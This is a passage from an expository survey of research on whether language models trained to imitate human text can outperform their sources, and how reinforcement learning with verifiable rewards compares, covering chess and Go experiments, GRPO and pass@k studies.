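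The imitator can outperform every player over many positions, when different players go wrong in different places. In a single position, it only ties with the players who found the best move, since they also score 100%. If each player finds the best move in 30% of positions and the errors are always spread across many different moves, the best player scores 30% and the low-temperature imitator scores 100%. Proposition 2 states that, in general, sampling at every temperature below some threshold beats the best expert if and only if always choosing the most probable answer does.

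Two further results show that an imitator can answer every question correctly even when its sources mostly guess. In Proposition 3, the data come from one expert who sometimes answers at random. With ten possible answers, an expert who guesses 90% of the time is right 19% of the time and gives each wrong answer 9% of the time, yet the imitator at low temperature is always right. In Proposition 4, each expert knows one subject perfectly and guesses on all the others. With a hundred such experts and fifty possible answers, the correct answer gets 2.98% of the probability and each wrong one gets 1.98%, so the low-temperature imitator again answers everything correctly.

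These proofs assume that people who don't know the answer guess evenly among the possibilities, but real guesses are often uneven. Many people who don't know the capital of Australia say Sydney, so a vote among them would pick Sydney. Further training on the crowd's answer would not necessarily correct the error. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with the most common of its own answers. If a wrong answer starts with at least 75% of the probability and each round uses 32 samples, it persists through ten rounds with a probability of at least 98%. This result applies to a model that adapts to one question in isolation. Training on many questions together can do better, because what the model learns from one question can help with another.

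### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on small language models, each with 50 million parameters, trained on human games from the chess site Lichess. The full collection held about a billion games from January to October 2023. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. Each learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, and was not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The record ends with the result, which the models learned to predict like any other text. They count as pure imitators because their training did not depend on winning or losing games of their own.

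The researchers then had each model play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model that failed to write a legal move in five attempts lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the model capped at 1000 nearer 1450. These two models beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 played about as well as the players it had learned from.

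In a blog post also called *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare the effect to a beginner who plays in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players and always makes the move that most of them shout. Each spectator blunders once or twice a game, but most of the spectators seldom blunder at the same moment, so the beginner avoids most of their mistakes.

The moves support this account. In 100 games the researchers analysed with Stockfish, lowering the temperature from 1 to near zero raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. The gain was over 5 points in some positions, and the researchers attribute most of the improvement to a small number of positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Maia 1, a model of a different design, is an earlier, independent example. It learned from players rated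 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500. Zhang and Malach name it as the main inspiration for their work.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 gained nothing because its sources were too alike. They argue that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble an error-prone 2000-rated one. Stronger players may share misunderstandings that voting cannot remove. To check, they measured how much players' moves varied in each position, on a scale from 0, when everyone makes the same move, to 1, when all legal moves are equally common. The average variation was highest among players rated up to 1000 and lowest among those rated up to 1500.

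That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. The measure only covers positions that occur more than 100 times, so it leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. All three models also ended up near 1500, which would happen if a small model that isn't given the board can't play much better than that, whatever its sources. A model trained on players rated up to 2000 would help separate the two explanations. If it also stopped near 1500, the model would probably be the limit.

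A rating of 1500 is far from superhuman. Zhang and Malach say this is roughly the average player's rating, while the best grandmasters are rated above 2800, on a somewhat different scale. The programs that beat world champions reached that level by searching ahead through possible moves, learning from the results of games against themselves, or both.

Zhang and colleagues also lowered the temperature of language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, and the models scored better on questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that reducing random error helps outside chess. Nobody compared the models with the best of the people who wrote their training text, so the result does not demonstrate transcendence.

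### Sources that know different things

Proposition 1 also assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered each input. This is seldom true in practice. For example, lawyers write most of the text about law. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption and distinguish three ways a model can outperform its sources. *Skill denoising* is the voting effect, which cancels errors that differ between sources. *Skill selection* means answering each question as the people who know about it would. *Skill generalization* means combining what different sources know into an answer that none of them could give.

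For skill selection, their Theorem 2.1 gives a condition that must hold if an imitator is to beat both of two experts, $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x)-g(b|x))\big] > 0.$$

Here $r_x(f_a)$ is how well expert $a$ does on input $x$, and $g(a|x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ comes from $a$. In words, each expert must tend to write more than the other on the inputs where that expert is better.

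Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On a test with equal parts of both subjects, each scores 50%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the imitator scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$, even at temperature 1. If they write equally about both subjects, it scores 50%, as in Proposition 1. If each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject, it scores 26%.

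The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the lawyer scores 60% on cryptography and the cryptographer only 50%, with everything else as before. The inequality still holds, but at temperature 1 the imitator scores 63% and the lawyer 75%. Mixing in another expert's answers doesn't help when one expert is better at everything, as the lawyer is here.

Tom Cunningham, then at the Integrity Institute, had described the same mechanism two years earlier in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). He writes that a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, but also questions about astrology like an astrologer. Imitation works well because people tend to write about what they know. In his model, if two people write down guesses about everything, the imitator learns roughly the average of their beliefs and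 does worse than each person on the questions that person had studied. This selection should fail on subjects where the least informed people write the most, such as conspiracy theories.

Abreu and colleagues tested all three mechanisms in an invented world, so that a model could not already know the answers. They took the structure of a collection of real facts and had another language model replace the names. The resulting world had about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts of the form "The head of government of X is Y". Simulated sources wrote paragraphs about this world. Each source had some facts right and others wrong, and each wrong fact had a false name of the same kind as the true one.

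In the denoising experiment, each source was right about a random share of the facts and made its own errors about the rest. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the sources' paragraphs. With 100 sources that were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model completed over 80% of them correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but close to 20% when it sampled at temperature 1. On an average fact, about 20 sources gave the correct name and the other 80 were spread over many false ones, much as the players were in the chess example.

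For skill selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each source a different accuracy on each one. A source with accuracy $s$ on a topic wrote down a fact from it with probability

$$\alpha s + (1-\alpha).$$

At $\alpha = 1$, sources never wrote about topics they knew nothing about, while at $\alpha = 0.8$ they still covered a fifth of the facts on those topics and got all of them wrong. The model did better as $\alpha$ rose, and with enough sources its accuracy was nearly perfect even when each source knew only 1% of the world. The paper presents selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions, but the simulated errors seem to have been random substitutions here as well, so voting probably contributed to the result. A harder test would give all the non-experts the same wrong answer.

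This form of selection uses the topic to determine which sources to follow. Labels can also serve this purpose. Zhang and colleagues mention the Decision Transformer, an earlier model trained on recorded attempts at a task, each labelled with its score. Users can prompt it for a higher score than any in the record. The scores are results, but of attempts that somebody else had already made, so this is still not outcome-based training.

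### Answers that no source could give

Cunningham gives a small example of how combining sources can produce something new. Three factors each raise or lower a quantity by an unknown amount. One person has seen that the total is 8 when all three raise it and 4 when only the second is reversed. The difference is twice the second factor's effect, so that effect is 2. Another person has seen a total of 8 when all three raise it and 6 when only the third is reversed, so the third factor's effect is 1. Neither person can work out the total when the second and third are both reversed. A model with both records can work out that the first factor contributes 5, and that the total is therefore $5 - 2 - 1 = 2$.

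Abreu and colleagues looked for the same ability in their invented world. One source knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Researchers call "Who governs the place where Glimmerhold died?" a two-hop question, because answering it takes two facts in succession. For this harder task they used a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It learned the individual facts and up to 80,000 two-hop facts that a single source knew in full, then had to answer about 65,000 two-hop questions that required combining facts from different sources.

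The model answered 34% of the questions correctly. The better of two shortcuts, giving the most common answer of the right kind, scored about 20%. More varied phrasing of the individual facts raised the model's score to 37%. The model knew nearly all the individual facts, so it usually failed at combining them.

The result is weaker than the researchers' own theory might lead one to hope. Their argument is that a learner with a preference for simple solutions will combine facts once that becomes simpler than memorising examples. Memorising $|D|$ two-hop examples takes $|D|$ entries. Storing the $|F|$ individual facts and applying them twice takes $|F|$ entries plus a fixed cost $\kappa$ for the extra step. The learner should therefore prefer to combine when

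$$|D| \ge |F| + \kappa.$$

With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, this holds if $\kappa$ is no more than 25,500. Nobody knows what $\kappa$ is for a real network, and real training may not find the simplest solution. In the experiment, accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples, but the supply of examples is limited by how many connected facts each source knows.

Writing out the intermediate step helped far more. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model named Galadron Abyss before giving its answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns generalization back into selection, because each written step is a question that some source could answer.

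In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) confirmed that models are bad at the silent version. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some of the people also appeared in two-hop training text, such as a statement about the birthday of somebody's friend. GPT-2 scored up to 76% on new two-hop questions about these people, but 1 to 2% on questions about people whose biographies gave only single facts, whatever the format of the training text. In several of these tests the model had also forgotten many of the single facts, but it scored just as badly where it could still recall 97% of them.

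This result need not contradict the 34%, because the two experiments withheld different things. Abreu and colleagues divided up the facts, so a person or place in a test question could have appeared in other two-hop examples. Karmim and colleagues kept some people out of all such examples. Their models seem to have learned to combine facts about particular people, rather than a general method for combining facts. Their largest model had only 774 million parameters, and all their text was synthetic.

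The design of the network also matters. Zhang and Chen found that a standard network answers almost no two-hop questions whose middle link is missing from the two-hop training examples (*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, 2026). They built networks that run twice and carry the middle link from one run to the next. Two of their three versions answered such questions almost perfectly when trained only to predict the answer. But when these networks were trained to predict every token, as ordinary language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell, although they still remembered both facts needed for the answer.

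Size helps to some extent. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes pretrained models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. On a two-hop question about three people's birth years, with every fact stated in the prompt, the best model scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. Much larger current models do better. With written reasoning switched off, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models in *ImplicitHop* (2026) combined two remembered facts correctly 37 to 64% of the time, but chains of four or more facts at most 12% of the time. These models were also trained further after pretraining, which may explain some of the improvement.

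A base model can also write out intermediate steps, since human writing contains many examples. Its weakness at silently combining what it has learned is therefore less serious when it has time to reason in words.

### Breadth, reliability and new combinations

Of the three mechanisms, skill selection leads most directly to superhuman breadth, one of the four forms of superiority. The theorem and the experiment both suggest that imitation is enough for it. Cunningham distinguishes between beating the best person over a whole set of questions and beating, on every question, the person who is best at it. He thinks imitation can easily achieve the first through averaging and specialisation. The second, which he calls "super-strong", requires something more, and a quality superintelligence would have to meet at least that standard.

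Denoising makes a model more reliable. Reliability isn't one of the four forms, but it makes speed and number more useful. A worker with an independent 1% chance of error at each step completes a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. With a 0.1% chance of error, the worker does so 90% of the time. But the model still plays the move, or gives the answer, that its sources favoured. Zhang and colleagues say that denoising offers no evidence that a model could produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

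Generalization comes closest to quality, since no single source could give the answers, but a group could still give many of them. Cunningham's example is translating between two languages when no one person speaks both, which two human translators can do through a third language. After a short conversation, two of the simulated sources could likewise work out who governs the place where Glimmerhold died.

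Cunningham also describes two mechanisms that could go further. The first is that a model may find patterns in recorded observations that people have missed. Suppose nobody had noticed the cycles in Venus's movements. A model asked where Venus will be in June should give the mistaken human answer, but if asked to continue an astronomer's log, it might give the right position, because it would be predicting an observation rather than an opinion. He knew of no clear case of a language model doing this, although simple statistical formulas have long made better predictions than experts given the same few clues.

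The other mechanism uses people's tacit knowledge. People can recognise a persuasive text or a good summary more easily than they can write one, so a model that has learned their judgements could search for a text that scores higher than any they would produce. Summaries from one such system beat human-written ones in 70% of comparisons, but the system had trained on ratings of its own summaries, which is outcome-based training. Using the learned judgements only to search, without updating the model's parameters, would avoid outcome-based training.

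Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not capture what they call skill discovery. The wording of each of their two-hop questions specifies which two relations to follow. Someone making a discovery usually has to find out which facts belong together before anyone has asked a question that connects them.

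## Comparisons of systems with and without outcome training

Imitation brought the small chess models only to about the level of an average player. To find out what outcome-based training adds, researchers have to compare systems trained with and without it that are otherwise as alike as possible. The first famous comparisons come from Go, and most of the recent ones come from language models.

### Go: the better predictor was the weaker player

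*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind built AlphaGo. The researchers first trained a network to predict the next human move, using about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server. The network predicted 57.0% of the moves in games it had not seen. The researchers then copied it and had the copy play against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Both networks had the same design and early training, and neither searched ahead in these games, so the difference comes from training on wins and losses.

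A year later, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without human games. It began by playing random moves against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and training adjusted its network to predict both the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

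For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted about 54% of the moves in a set of professional games, while the self-trained network predicted about 49% after three days of training. But when both played using search, the self-trained player overtook the human-trained one within the first day. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

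A prediction score measures how often a network agrees with people, whether or not they were right. Suppose 60% of experts play a sound move in some position and 40% play a better one. A network that always picks the popular move scores 60% there, while one that always picks the better move scores only 40% but wins more games. The score also treats all disagreements alike, so a harmless alternative lowers it as much as a losing blunder. Accuracy therefore misleads when one of the networks being compared has learned to win rather than to predict, but it was still a good guide among networks trained only on human games. In the AlphaGo work, small gains in those networks' accuracy brought large gains in strength.

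Imitation kept one advantage in the full AlphaGo program, which used a network to suggest moves and then searched ahead to examine them. The program played better with suggestions from the human-trained network than with those from the self-trained copy, even though the copy was stronger on its own. The researchers thought this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while training on wins concentrates on a single best one. Language models show a similar loss of variety.

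Go is the clearest case of outcome-based training producing superhuman play, though only in one narrow game. Conditions were unusually good because the rules determine who won and a computer can easily play millions of games. Search during play also contributed a great deal. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Search is not itself outcome-based training, but the player trained on human games also used search and still lost.

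### Chess strength inherited from an engine

*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to offer a counterexample. Its 270-million-parameter network, also from Google DeepMind, never played a game during training. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on weak players' games were about a fifth of the size and reached about 1500.

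The two projects differed most in what the networks learned to predict. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave about 15 billion estimates. Their network learned to predict these estimates and plays the move it rates highest.

Stockfish's developers keep a change to the engine only if it does well in thousands of test games. Part of the engine's evaluation network learned from the data of Leela Chess Zero, a program trained by self-play, so the network is a case of distillation. It shows that a network can store the results of extensive search and selection and use them without searching, but someone had to run the selection first.

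### Rewards for checkable answers, and pass@k

For language models, the usual counterpart of training on wins is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as correct final answers or passed tests. In the most common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Its advantage is the distance from the group's average reward $\bar r$, measured in standard deviations $\sigma_r$:

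$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

If one of eight answers is correct, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct answer has an advantage of 2.65, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.38. Training makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

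This training clearly raises the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt. It could do so by making the model solve problems that were previously out of its reach, or by making it do reliably what it already did occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

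$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A base model might solve each of ten problems with probability 5%. After reinforcement learning, it might solve seven of them with probability 90% and never solve the other three.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 70% |

The trained model is far better at giving a good answer in a single attempt. But the base model can solve all ten problems, and its pass@k is higher when k is 24 or more. In this example, training improved reliability but reduced the range of problems the model can solve.

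### Base models overtake after many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B) with versions trained by GRPO. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models usually caught up when each had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

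They also followed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model through 450 steps of training on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
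| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the training problems, first-attempt success more than quadrupled, while the share of problems solved at least once fell by about 3 percentage points. On the new problems, most of the first-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, and the share solved at least once kept falling afterwards.

Results on individual problems show the same pattern. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a set of programming problems, the model solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 20 after it, only one of which was new. Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, though for only two problems, and found that they were among the answers the base model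 was already likely to write.

The pattern does not hold on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Models trained with each of the six reinforcement learning algorithms scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts, with 96.4 to 97.4% against 96.2%. The base model's score left little room for improvement, so this is weak evidence either way. The programming and image experiments started from models that had already had further training, so only the mathematics experiments compare outcome-trained models with base models.

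Yue and colleagues suggest why reinforcement learning discovers new strategies in Go but rarely does so in language models. A Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, and a program can learn from random play. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000, for hundreds of tokens in a row, so random writing would practically never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by making sensible answers likely. But the model then almost never tries anything else, and reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries.

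Distillation did extend the range of problems a model could solve in these tests. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger outcome-trained model, solved considerably more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So a small model can learn solutions it would rarely have found itself, if they have already been found by another source.

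### Sharper sampling without a reward

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's likely answers more likely, a different way of sampling might do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this idea. Its method gives each complete answer $x$ a probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the answer's probability under the model and $\alpha$ is 4. This makes the most probable answers more probable and the rest less so.

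Low-temperature sampling acts as a vote when the answer is a single move, but it works differently on long answers because it sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a solution has two steps, and the model writes A then B with probability 40%, B then A with 30%, and B then B with 30%. The most probable solution is A then B, but low-temperature sampling will usually start with B because the total probability of solutions starting with B is 60%.

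| Method | A then B | B then A | B then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low temperature (0.25) | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| Sharpening whole answers ($\alpha = 4$) | 61% | 19% | 19% |

Low-temperature sampling favours a first step with several mediocre continuations over one with a single good continuation. Karan and Du think this matters in reasoning, where one bad step can spoil everything after it.

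Computing $p(x)^\alpha$ for every possible answer is impossible, so the algorithm approximates it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random place in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything from there. It chooses randomly between the old and new versions, favouring the one with the higher probability under the model. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. No step uses information about whether an answer is correct. On MATH500, this took nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

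| Model and method | MATH500 | Programming (HumanEval) | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, sharpened answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
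| Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sharpened answers | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

On MATH500, sharpening gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 87% of the improvement that reinforcement learning did. Low temperature alone gave it 67%, so much of what looks like the effect of training can be reproduced by sampling the base model less randomly. Sharpening also beat the trained models in programming, but this is less impressive because their reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. The largest gap in the paper is even weaker evidence. The third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, scored 73.2% in programming with sharpening and 13.4% after GRPO, but it had scored 21.3% before GRPO, so the training had made it worse. It was also an instruction-tuned model, not a base model.

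Like voting, sharpening would reinforce a common mistake and suppress a correct idea that few people have written down. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide sampling, but such refinements still rely on the model's own probabilities. These methods can bring out what a base model tends to get right, which includes much of school and competition mathematics.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied the models' internal activity. They took reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning, and grouped the sentences they wrote by the internal activity that accompanied them. This gave between 5 and 15 kinds of step for each model, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that, when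 added, makes the base model write such a step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model determines when to add which direction.

When the reasoning model was trained by reinforcement learning alone, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics test scores between the base model and the reasoning model, while changing only around 5 to 12% of the tokens. For example, if the base model scored 40% and the reasoning model 80%, the hybrid would score about 70%. When the reasoning model was distilled, the hybrid closed only 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation adds new ones. Their conclusion agrees with what Yue and colleagues found by counting solved problems.

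The hybrid still depends on the reasoning model, which runs alongside the base model throughout and determines when to intervene. Knowing when to check a calculation may be a large part of being good at mathematics. The directions also come from training the base model to match the reasoning model's next token wherever the two disagreed. The comparison between 76% and 11% involves models from different developers with different training recipes, although the difference held at both sizes where the researchers could match them.

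### Evidence that training can extend a model's reach

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. First-attempt scores rose by about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model found solutions where the starting model had failed at every number of attempts tested. The range of problems the model could solve given many attempts grew most where the starting model had been weakest, and shrank on some mathematics tests.

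This is good evidence that long reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. It is less useful for comparing systems with and without outcome-based training, because the starting model was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so both models had already benefited from such training.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, offer a theory that would explain both results. They consider a single choice among several actions. Let $\pi(v)$ be the probability of action $v$, $\hat A(v)$ its advantage and $\eta$ the size of a training step. The score from which the model computes the probability of $v$ then changes on average by

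$$\eta\,\pi(v)\Big[(1-\pi(v))\,\hat A(v)-\sum_{u\neq v}\pi(u)\,\hat A(u)\Big].$$

Because of the leading factor $\pi(v)$, the probability of an action the model almost never takes hardly changes, however good the action is. Early training therefore strengthens the decent solutions the model already finds and has little effect on rare, better ones. Once a decent solution has nearly all the probability, $1-\pi(v)$ is close to zero and the solution's probability stops growing. If the model then tries the better solution, that solution has the higher advantage and can begin to replace the decent one. Yao and colleagues call these stages exploitation and exploration. Training would therefore reduce a model's range at first but could increase it if continued long enough.

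The two stages appear in a simulation with three actions, one of which earns a higher reward than the others. When rewards are only 1 or 0, all correct answers earn the same reward, so the pressure to move from one correct solution to another has to come from elsewhere in the algorithm. The theory may describe the stages correctly but overstate how strongly real training pushes towards the second.

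The experiments compared the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B model with versions trained by ordinary GRPO and by a variant that learns only from answers scoring below their group's average. The variant makes those answers less likely and redistributes their probability among the alternatives in proportion to how likely each already was. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the base model and the GRPO model each solved 14 within 256 attempts, and the variant solved 20. On AIME 2024, the GRPO model solved 22 and the base model 20. In these tests, even ordinary GRPO did not reduce the number of math problems the model could solve.

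*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses problems on which GRPO learns nothing because every attempt fails. If 256 attempts at a problem all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1.2%, and a group of eight attempts would contain a correct one less than a tenth of the time. Each round of the method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability by sampling 256 answers to each problem. It then trains the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model, followed by ordinary GRPO. The paper reports three rounds on each of five models.

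The curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the five models failed to solve a problem within 256 attempts in 538 cases. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these. The total fell only to 350, so they must also have failed in 38 cases that they could solve before.

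The average of −0.5 for standard reinforcement learning combines large gains and large losses. The training raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, above the 33.3% that the curriculum achieved, but lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. In these data, standard reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't do so reliably.

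Some of the scores are hard to believe. One of the five starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved no AIME 2024 problems at the first attempt in the paper's tests and only 16.7% within 256 attempts, although DeepSeek reported a first-attempt score of 86% for the same model. The test conditions, perhaps a tight limit on answer length, must have lowered its score, so part of the improvement may come from learning to work under those conditions. The paper also gives two first-attempt scores for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 after the curriculum, 63.9% and 46.1%. At least three of the five starting models had already received training beyond pretraining.

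Even if the gains are real, they do not come from rewards alone. Imitating the teacher's solutions lets the model solve problems it never solved before, and GRPO then makes these successes frequent. A person could write 43 worked solutions in a few days, so the method might work without an outcome-trained teacher, but Cai and colleagues did not test this.

### What success in many attempts shows

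Whether a model "can" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof, as would a program that types at random. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number for a developer to run. But if training raised a solution's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, it would in practice have given the model a new ability.

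Some of the successes are also luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. Models do not guess evenly, but a model whose answers vary more has more chances to be lucky. This may account for part of the variant's lead on AIME 2025 in the experiments by Yao and colleagues, since their training increased the variety of its answers. Luck matters even more on multiple-choice tests. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, their base model scored 100% at 256 attempts and the GRPO model 90.6%, but random guessing would also score almost 100%. The GRPO model's lower score shows that it kept repeating the same wrong answers, so it had lost variety but not necessarily knowledge.

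Yue and colleagues tried to rule out luck by reading the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, 24 of the base model's 25 solved problems had at least one correct line of reasoning, as did 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. In programming, guessing hardly helps because a solution has to pass several tests. Luck therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' success, although the samples are small.

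The reading may have been generous. As an example of correct reasoning, the paper prints the base model's solution to a problem about 900 residents and their possessions. In its last attempt, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It also calculates 437 plus twice 234 as 805, which is also 100 too low. The two errors cancel when it subtracts one number from the other, so its answer, 73, is right. The method in that attempt is sound, but a reader who required every step to be correct would not pass it.

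The greatest limitation of pass@k is that somebody has to pick out the correct answer. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts also produces 255 wrong answers. A proof checker or a set of program tests can find the right one, but business plans and new scientific theories usually have no such checker. Voting among the answers fails when the correct one is rare.

Long tasks make the dependence stronger. On a 20-step task with one attempt per step, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step finishes 12% of the time, while a model with a 5% chance practically never finishes. If a checker can test every step before the next begins, the second model needs only about 400 attempts in total. So greater reliability at tasks a model could already do may let it complete much longer tasks, unless checks along the way are easy and mistakes are reversible. A study that finds no new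 solutions to short problems can miss this effect.

### How free of outcome training the base models are

All these comparisons assume that a base model has had no outcome-based training. This is literally true, but its training text may include output from models that had such training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* that they generated mathematical text for pretraining with Qwen2-Math-Instruct, an earlier model that had gone through reinforcement learning. Some effects of outcome-based training therefore reached Qwen2.5-Math-7B through distillation, and it is the main base model in the experiments of Karan and Du and of Yao and colleagues.

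Systems with and without outcome training have since become harder to tell apart. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model whose training includes a separate "reasoning stage", and recommends measuring such models with many attempts and no worked examples. If the text for such a stage comes from outcome-trained models, the results are weak evidence of what a model can achieve by predicting human writing.

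Base models may also have memorised the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem's wording. It completed more than half of the MATH500 problems word for word, but none from a newer set. A model that has memorised a problem may well have been trained on its solution too.

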